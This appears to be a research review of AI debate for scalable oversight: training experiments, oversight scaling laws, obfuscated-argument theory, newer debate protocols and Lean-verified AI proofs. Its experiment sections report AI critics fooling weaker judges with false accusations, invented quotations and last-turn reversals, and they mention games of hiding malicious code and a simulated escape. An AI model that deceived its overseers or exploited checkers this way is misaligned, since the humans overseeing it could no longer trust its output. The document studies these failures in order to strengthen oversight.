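In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. A critic that always wins is useless for training, because the generator gets no reward whether its solution is correct or wrong, so t − f is zero. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing the excess. They think that without some such restriction, debate training will normally lead speakers to exploit the judge.

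The 150-word cap may leave too little room to explain a subtle error to a judge who could not have found it alone. It addresses one known weakness, and critics may find others. Even at 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

A truthful critic can struggle to convince the judge even when its incentives are right. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded critics for correctly classifying solutions, and the critics learned to do this reasonably well. When the researchers then rewarded critics for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, progress was slow. The critics could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

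Rebuttals became useful when the judge was weaker. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Critics then learned to bluff with false accusations and invented quotations, and they easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a rebuttal, though the generator's replies were often as shrill as the critiques. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had no training and were free to agree. Rebuttals probably help more when critics have learned to make things up.

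Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, likewise found that additional rounds made debates harder to exploit. They imitated training by generating many responses and keeping those that scored best. They found that a fixed critic worked about as well as one that improved along with the generator, whereas in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues a fixed critic did no better than none. Selecting among responses can only find behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so Gould, Martin and colleagues' method may underestimate what critics and generators learn over a long training run, whether helpful or harmful.

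### When the critic misleads and accuracy still rises

In the second training experiment, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained one model to both propose solutions and criticize them, using the harder questions from a standard set of competition problems. The speakers were versions of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracy reached by training with no critic and that reached by training on correct answers.

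Meanwhile, in the version with a rebuttal and a closing statement, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong, emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly.

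A proposer could still learn mathematics from such a judge because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same question and rewarded those that scored above their average, so only differences between attempts counted. Suppose the critic has driven the judge to accept just 10% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's verdict is right only 36% of the time, but the proposer still gains by being right because correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. Judge accuracy can therefore fall sharply while the truth advantage stays positive. The proposer loses this incentive if the critic becomes good enough to defeat correct and wrong solutions equally often.

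Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which never rewarded the critic for honesty and gave it the last word. Both were also true of the main debates at Google DeepMind, where the judge remained reliable, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The length limit is a likely reason for the difference. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn (somewhat under 600 words), about four times the largest cap that Kenton and colleagues used. When Kenton and colleagues removed their cap, their critic also came to dominate.

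The difficulty of the problems may have mattered too. Qwen3 had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to restrict how long it could reason. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to point out and can otherwise win only by misleading the judge. With harder problems, honest criticism succeeds more often. Neither experiment varied the length limit and the difficulty one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' published results come from a single run of each version.

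### Wider gaps in ability

In both experiments the judge was weaker than the speakers, but not vastly weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They had existing AI models play four games in which one side tries to get something past an overseer: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a malicious function in a program, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They compared success in each game with the models' general ability, measured by Elo ratings like those in chess.

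A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, so the overseer does not have to face the strongest system directly. But every step has to succeed, and ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only 60% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 rating points, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with the hidden function and 9.4% in the simulated escape. All four rates fall when the system being overseen is stronger.

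Debate did best partly because more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters, who faced equally capable opponents, were no better at defeating the judge. But a judge was also more likely to succeed by guessing in debate. Engels and colleagues based their debates on 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which each question had two possible answers. If theirs did too, a judge who guessed would be right half the time, and 51.7% is hardly better. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

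If debate can reduce a hard question to a small one that the judge can settle, it should help most when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is wide. The mathematics debates at Google DeepMind only partly reduced the question in this way. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number. A judge who accepted the critic's objection might therefore still have had to solve the whole problem.

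## Can a debate expose one false step in an argument too long to read?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal for AI debate, aimed to spare the judge from solving the whole problem. The debaters are supposed to narrow their disagreement until it is simple enough for the judge to settle directly. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or flight prices, because each speaker has to answer the other's last point and loses by changing the subject.

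Irving and colleagues picture the full case for an answer as a tree of every argument, every reply, and every reply to those replies. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both debaters choose their points well, the result of the debate is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm this for any particular setting.

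### Ten choices and one check

One of their mathematical examples shows how few steps it can take to find an error. Suppose Alice says there are 173 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024, when there are really 172. To check this alone, a judge would have to test 1,024 numbers. Instead, the judge asks Alice how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, but hers have to add up to 173, so at least one must be wrong. She says 97 and 76, so the error is in the second half.

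Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split her 76 primes between the numbers from 513 to 768 and those from 769 to 1,024. She says 38 and 38. The second count should be 37, so Bob points to that quarter. After ten such choices, one number is left, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has had to call prime. The judge only has to check ten simple additions and see that 1,001 equals 7 × 11 × 13. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, Bob would have ended at a number she had described correctly, whichever ranges he chose.

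Decomposition means splitting a claim into sub-claims that together settle it. Debaters can use it to find an error in a calculation of 1,024 steps. Alice gives the result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the half he chose, and after ten choices they disagree about a single step. Doubling the length adds only one choice, so a calculation of about a million steps needs 20.

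Irving and colleagues hoped to treat ordinary proofs in a similar way. They imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice cannot attack the theorem, because she has said the first mistake comes later. The dispute might end at an inference the judge can check from its logical form, without knowing what the technical words mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are any good at checking statements they do not understand.

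### How little the judge has to do

The theory of computation gives a more general measure of what this kind of judge could decide. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows only moderately with the length of the question. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can work out directly. If one speaker shows it a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

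With two perfect debaters, the same program can answer any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Counting primes is an example, because the computer has to remember only the number it has reached and the total so far. Checking every number up to one with 300 digits would take far too long, but a debate about the total would need only about 1,000 choices. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every such problem. But it suggested that a weak judge need not limit debate to easy questions.

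They also tried a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only four or six bright pixels of each image. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and neither could fake one.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's win rate, liar free to change story | Honest player's win rate, liar committed to one digit |
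|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar had to name a false digit before any pixel was revealed, and counted as winning if any of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge. Even so, the honest player won far more often than when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit. Successful lies often passed off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Similarly, no quotation could show that the alien-ship story never mentioned bounty hunters.

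The experiment shows that well-chosen evidence can make up for the judge seeing very little of the image. But both players could see the whole image, so the experiment did not test whether an honest player can find a flaw in a long argument.

A more recent result concerns how much of a debate the judge has to read. In the method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation. Bob either accepts her work or gives the position of a step that does not follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then looks up that step's two inputs and its result. If each step is a simple logical operation on single bits, the number of bits that the judge has to read is at most

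log₂(number of steps) + 3.

This comes to 13 bits for 1,024 steps, 23 for about a million and 43 for about a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge cannot do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits, and choosing some of them at random would reduce that number by at most a few.

Debate saves work only for the judge. Alice still has to write out the entire computation, and Bob has to know which step is wrong. The proofs assume that both have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where debaters have limited computing power as an open problem.

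### Somebody has to find the false step

Bob could send the judge to the right half of Alice's range only because he had counted the primes himself. If he had guessed at each of the ten choices, he would have reached the false step once in 1,024 debates. Even with a 90% chance of choosing correctly each time, he would have reached it in only 35% of debates, and Alice would have won the rest with a false claim.

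Less mathematical examples depend on the same assumption. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), an AI programmer submits a large change to some software, and an AI reviewer says that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. They narrow the dispute to which version of a library the software uses. A human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. But the reviewer first has to discover that the function fails on that input, which may be the hardest part of the job.

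*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the theory. A proof that the honest side has a winning strategy does not guarantee that it can find that strategy. Irving and colleagues wanted the two debaters to be about equally strong, so that each could refute the other's lies. Equal strength does not help if a flaw is too hard for either debater to find. Even if the honest debater finds it, the judge may run out of patience during the rebuttal, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out.

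### Flaws that neither side can locate

The problem appeared in practice when researchers asked people to play AI debaters. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems between people who knew the subject well. The judges, recruited online, had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would be careful readers who could not solve the problems themselves.

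One problem was about what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. As Beth Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which let the opponent ask one of the debater's teammates what the word meant. The teammate had seen the debate only up to the point where the debater used the word, and so could not know which meaning would be convenient later. (With AI debaters, a saved copy could answer.) The researchers also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knew where the error was could win the points back by exposing it, while a dishonest one who picked claims at random would keep losing points.

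Barnes and Christiano thought such rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but they found no rule for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion, and both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither can find the flaw with reasonable effort. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano show how in formal logic. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these prove F. Because F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true.

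The debater can then defend each of the two claims in a similar way. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if it is true that B implies A, then A". If A is true, both claims hold. If A is false, exactly one of them fails, and which one depends on B. After a second round of splitting there are four claims, and exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. The splitting therefore hides the error, whereas ten rounds led the judge to it in the debate about primes.

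In the physics debates, the dishonest debater did the equivalent by choosing a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The sub-claim also had to sound like something an honest debater would say. By repeating this many times, the dishonest debater either ended up defending something true or collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

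The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the method works. They had written several of these arguments and judged by eye that the flaws would be hard to find. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said nobody had tested this systematically. Rohin Shah, in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and suspected that existing techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it. But people who design debates still take it seriously, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls it a major obstacle to rules that provably lead to the right answer.

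### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that is the product of two very large primes. Quick tests can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors, but no publicly known method could find the factors of this one in a practical amount of time.

Two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, and presents a test result and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it does not, picks a number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably identify a false claim for any X could factor the number.

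If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into many intervals and says that each contains no factor, at most two of these claims are false. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the honest debater then has to search every interval, which is the kind of exhaustive search that splitting the argument was meant to avoid. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find.

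Barnes and Christiano do not believe this example would defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than finding the factors. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is sound, whereas the honest debater's failure to find a factor would show almost nothing. Barnes added in the interview that the proof would not be very long. Barnes and Christiano included the example because it is easy to follow, and they thought the arguments about physics were harder to distinguish from honest ones.

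### One flaw in 10,000 steps

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. The speaker says every step is sound, and the opponent says there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. The judge has time to check 100 steps and, with no better guide, picks them at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess either.

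If exactly one step is false, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. If the argument is sound, all 100 checks will come back clean, but this also happens 99% of the time when the argument is flawed. A judge who started with even odds should therefore believe, after 100 clean checks, that the argument is sound with probability

1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50.3%.

A judge who accepts every argument that passes will accept all the sound ones and 99% of the flawed ones, a truth advantage of one percentage point. To become 95% confident that an argument is sound, the judge would have to check about 9,470 steps without finding an error.

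The judge could do much better if the conclusion survived a few false steps. Suppose the conclusion is false only if at least 300 of the 10,000 steps are false. If it is false, 100 random checks will find at least one false step about 95% of the time. After 100 clean checks, a judge who started with even odds can be over 95% confident in the conclusion. The judge's success therefore depends on the argument's sensitivity, meaning how easily a few false steps overturn the conclusion.

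Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, debate can support arguments small enough for them to find a single flaw if there is one, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. This shrinks the set of questions that debate might settle from the complexity class PSPACE to the class MA. MA is roughly the set of questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check in a reasonable time, with some help from random sampling.

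Small here means small for the debaters. A proof of several hundred pages may be far too long for the judge, but an AI opponent that can check every page can find the bad lemma, and the debate can then narrow to it. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in terms the judge understands, so that each could quote any unsupported passage in the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work and thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice. But this method covers only arguments that the debaters can write down in full, and the original hope was that they could explore a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write down.

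### Should the judge be suspicious?

If judges distrust every long argument that a mistake in any step could ruin, they may reject honest arguments along with obfuscated ones, because both can have this structure. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about their physics problems, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater on the most detailed claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. If 30 independent claims are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%.

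Another possible but unreliable warning sign is a difference between a debater's argument and the reasoning that led to the debater's belief. An honest expert often reaches an answer by a shortcut that a layperson would not accept, and then has to construct a longer argument for the judge.

The honest debater could also open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument looks deliberately confusing. Barnes called this the obvious next step but expected the reasons for such a judgment to be hard to justify. Long experience with similar problems may lead a physicist to feel that one approach is messy and another is clean. Barnes said that in a dispute about mechanics, an argument about forces might look suspicious to her if one about energy would have been simpler, but that in quantum physics she would not know what a reasonable argument looked like.

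A speaker with a sound argument has another reply available, which is that a flaw would have been found by now. How much this is worth depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws. Let r be the chance that the opponent would find one if it existed. If the opponent finds nothing, a judge who started with even odds should believe that the argument is sound with probability

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 90%, this is about 91%. If r is 1%, it is again about 50.3%. So the reply can be very strong, but only if the judge has good reason to think r is high. A record of how often the opponent had found errors planted in similar arguments would help the judge estimate r, provided that real errors were no harder to find than planted ones.

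Experts can easily overestimate r. In the Institute for Advanced Study's summer 2014 newsletter, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described two examples from his own work. Starting in 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their research without noticing that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, checked every step. The lemma was false as stated, but a weaker version was enough for everything people had used it for.

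The other example closely resembles an obfuscated argument, except that nobody was being dishonest. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument implying that the main result of a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov was false. But Simpson could not show where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in their paper or in his. Voevodsky remained sure that he was right until 2013. Other mathematicians avoided the result but did not publicly challenge it. Both examples show that specialists can fail to find a flaw even when they have years to look. They cannot show how often such mistakes occur, because they are cases that somebody eventually noticed.

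The most radical response would be to reject any claim whose supporters cannot explain it step by step, but this would also exclude much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could verify.

AI models probably also know a great deal that they cannot justify step by step. Lechner and colleagues expect an AI system's advantage over people to come less from raw computing power than from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. If a model relies on a pattern that held throughout its training data, debaters could in principle split the data in half again and again and check how well the pattern worked in each part. But Barnes considers it unreasonable to expect them to remember how well it worked in each part. The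 honest debater would then be unable to give the judge a short reason to believe the conclusion, just like somebody defending an obfuscated argument.

Some newer debate rules, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, are designed to reject long, sensitive arguments, even though some of these arguments have true conclusions.

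## Which arguments too long to read can still be checked?

Since 2023, theorists have designed several kinds of debate in which a liar cannot win just by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. Each works only for certain arguments. The earliest is for arguments the speaker can write out in full.

### Writing everything down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of training a language model to draft legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having experts read every draft would be far too expensive. In the paper's debates, Alice again writes out every step, and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes.

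The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work required of an honest debater as well as the judge. The 2018 theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In this version, an honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to work through the argument once, and still wins against a liar with unlimited power. The liar's extra power doesn't help because every step is written out and small enough for a person to judge. In the dispute about RSA-2048, for instance, a liar could not just assert that an enormous range of numbers contains no factor, since no judge could check that in one step. The liar would have to write out a separate division for every number in the range. An honest debater could write out the quick test that shows RSA-2048 is not prime.

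The drawback is that somebody has to produce a complete argument that careful people could check given enough time. An AI programmer would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Bob also has to predict accurately what people would say about each step.

People often disagree, so the 2023 paper includes a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is combining studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people about that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. When the honest side follows the rules, a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, which gives truth an advantage of at least 20 percentage points. A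 judge who took the majority verdict of about 130 such debates would be right 99% of the time.

The number of opinions the judge must sample depends on how much small errors affect the conclusion. Suppose shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by up to K points. The number of opinions needed then grows with K². If K is 100 in an argument with 10,000 steps, the debate saves the judge essentially no work. Even if K is 1, the constants in the paper imply roughly 20 million opinions about the disputed step, so the theorem shows how the number of opinions grows but does not provide a practical method.

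### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Writing out a huge argument in full means giving up the option of exploring only a small part of it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to restore that option with prover-estimator debate. They designed it to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but does not have to say which is false. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and they split that sub-claim in turn. Each round before the last is scored by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. The last round is scored by comparing his estimate with a human judgement. Alice gains points in proportion to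 any discrepancy if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses points if she did not.

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs 100 sub-claims to be true and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, and Bob's estimate is then off by only one percentage point. If she splits that sub-claim into 100 parts with another hidden flaw, his error falls to about 0.01 points. Alice would have won if Bob had to find the flaw, but she gains almost nothing when he can give probabilities instead.

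The same thing happens when all 100 sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can still say that one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim, so Alice again gains almost nothing. The rules cannot distinguish this true argument from the flawed one, so they reject both.

To win with a true claim, Alice needs a stable way of splitting it. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the individual sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most

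ρ × ε.

For the 100 essential sub-claims, ρ is 100, because an error of one point on each can turn a certain truth into a certain falsehood. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with asking whether most studies find a drug effective when two-thirds of them do. In the drug example ρ is 4, so to deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to underestimate at least one favourable study by 25 points or more, and Alice can choose that study.

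Alice needs only one stable decomposition, and training gives her a reason to look for one. For example, a programmer could supply many overlapping tests, so that Bob could doubt each test individually and still conclude that the code is probably right. But for some true claims, Alice may be unable to find a stable decomposition.

Rejecting these claims can still be better than trusting every long argument. Suppose only 30% of true claims have a stable argument, and a judge accepts those and no false claims. The truth advantage is then 30 percentage points. Checking 100 random steps of a 10,000-step argument with a single flaw gave an advantage of one point.

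The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Bob may still lose to a false claim on some of them. His best strategy can also depend on Alice's in complicated ways. The computing power he is allowed in the proof includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99.

The paper's original definition of stability was wrong, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and became coauthors of the corrected version, dated July 2026.

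### Checking evidence at random

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the sub-claims settle the claim, for example by majority. If Bob shows that too few errors could overturn the conclusion, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random and she defends it in the same way, until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

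Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. She says that 66 do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie, even if he has no idea which papers are bad. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the assumption, she may need just one lie to claim a false majority, and Bob's chance of catching it is 1 in 50.

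In general, if Alice says that a share s of the papers support her and the majority decides, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least

(s − ½) / s.

The sensitivity, ρ, is 1 divided by this chance. It is 4 when two-thirds of the papers are on her side, and 50 when only 50 of the 99 are.

Whether a paper is sound may also be too hard for a person to judge directly. Suppose Alice splits that question into 99 smaller ones, and each of those into 99 more. The full argument then has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is 4 at all three levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. He will usually miss it in a single debate, but over n debates his chance of catching at least one lie is

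1 − (63/64)ⁿ,

which reaches 99% after about 292 debates. The judge makes 292 judgements instead of 970,299. The table shows how the number of debates depends on Alice's margin, if it is the same at every level.

| Sub-claims that Alice says are on her side | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Debates needed for a 99% chance, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 in 9 | 50 |
| Two-thirds | 1 in 4 | 292 |
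| 60% | 1 in 6 | 992 |
| 55% | 1 in 11 | 6,127 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 in 50 | about 576,000 |

An argument can depend on a single claim without having high sensitivity. If everyone can see that the conclusion depends only on claim 37, Bob chooses claim 37 every time and the sensitivity is 1. Arguments are difficult to check when an error in any one of many claims could overturn the conclusion.

The new rules cover the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate, but their guarantee applies to each question separately. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and a dishonest Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate in this example, whatever strategy she uses. Alice still has to know the right answers to her own sub-claims.

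### Why other rules cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that the work of checking a sensitive argument is unavoidable under their assumptions. Even if a checker can see how the whole argument fits together, question Alice freely and choose which claims at the bottom to examine, there will be some set of claims that the checker is unlikely to examine but that would overturn the conclusion if they were false. Unless the checker examines one of them, the false argument looks exactly like the true one.

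With three levels of sensitivity 4, a checker who examines m claims has a chance of accepting a true argument that exceeds the chance of accepting a false one by at most m/64. To be right 99% of the time on both true and false arguments, the checker has to examine at least 63 claims. This total includes claims that Bob examines for the judge by predicting what a person would say, so doubly-efficient debate does not contradict the result. The judge would look at only one of the 970,299 claims, but Bob would first have to go through all of them.

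The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what people would say about a claim is to ask them. Some of the most powerful results in computer science avoid this restriction by using the code of the program whose work they check. Nobody can read a human judge's code, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will transfer. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement would allow better rules.

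*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can check a long computation with a single database lookup and no opponent if the database's answers follow a suitable algebraic pattern and the speaker's computing power is limited. A database may have more of this structure than a human judge. The paper also shows that the judge needs no opponent if the conclusion stays the same when a small share of answers are wrong. Both results avoid the need for two equally able AI systems that will oppose each other. But the speaker and judge need an exact description of the whole computation at the start, whereas in the debates Alice can split her claims as she goes.

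Chen and colleagues suggest making more arguments stable through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That would protect a conclusion from occasional human mistakes, but it would not make a liar's single false step easier to find. If five people judge each of 10,000 essential steps, the liar has to misreport only three of the 50,000 answers to change the majority on one step. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would be more useful.

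### Proofs that a computer checks

Long mathematical proofs usually have to be right at every step, so rules that reject arguments sensitive to a single error suit them poorly. A computer can check every step if the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says that when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, which probably means that no fast method exists.

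The proof and some of the other results had Lean certificates, but the next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the results. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She then spent weeks studying the proof with other specialists and with GPT-6 Astra. In early November she gave a three-hour lecture on how it works, which Aaronson (2026) posted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, but she did not get to one major part of the analysis. In the meantime, people could rely on the theorem because of the certificate.

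Proofs can now be too long for anyone to read. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second, day and night, would take 201 days. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had also produced a Lean version of its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

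If Lean works correctly, it never accepts a proof of a false formal statement, so the truth advantage equals the share of true statements that the speaker can prove. But people must trust the small program at Lean's core, which has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses and wants them fixed urgently, though he saw no sign of this happening. Mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

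People also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2. Someone who carelessly added a condition that nothing satisfies could get a certificate for a theorem that looks impressive but is empty. Even a careful translation can differ from the published text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check one of their theorems about doubly-efficient debate, but the Lean version generates random numbers differently and uses different constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in Lean.

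People can still misread the significance of a theorem when its formal statement is correct. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and in November 2026 a start-up announced that an AI had proved it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. A computer scientist with 137,000 followers on X announced that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, but the theorem rules out only one type of quantum speed-up, which most researchers already doubted.

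### Everyday, scientific and policy arguments

Many everyday arguments are easy to check because they are short or would still hold if some of the evidence were wrong. A trip to Bali may depend on a passport, a flight and a visa, and a traveller can check all three. A restaurant with 900 good reviews out of 1,000 would still have mostly good reviews if 300 of the 900 were fake. But the claim that a program has no security flaws depends on every part of the code, so one mistake can make it false. It is much easier to show that the program has a flaw, because a single working attack proves it.

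In science, counting studies can give a stable argument, but only if the count is a good guide to the truth. Suppose 40 of the 66 papers supporting a claim use the same data. A random check can confirm that each paper supports the claim, but together the 40 may provide little more evidence than one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that existing forms of debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The sensitivity rules assume everyone has already agreed on a sound way to combine it.

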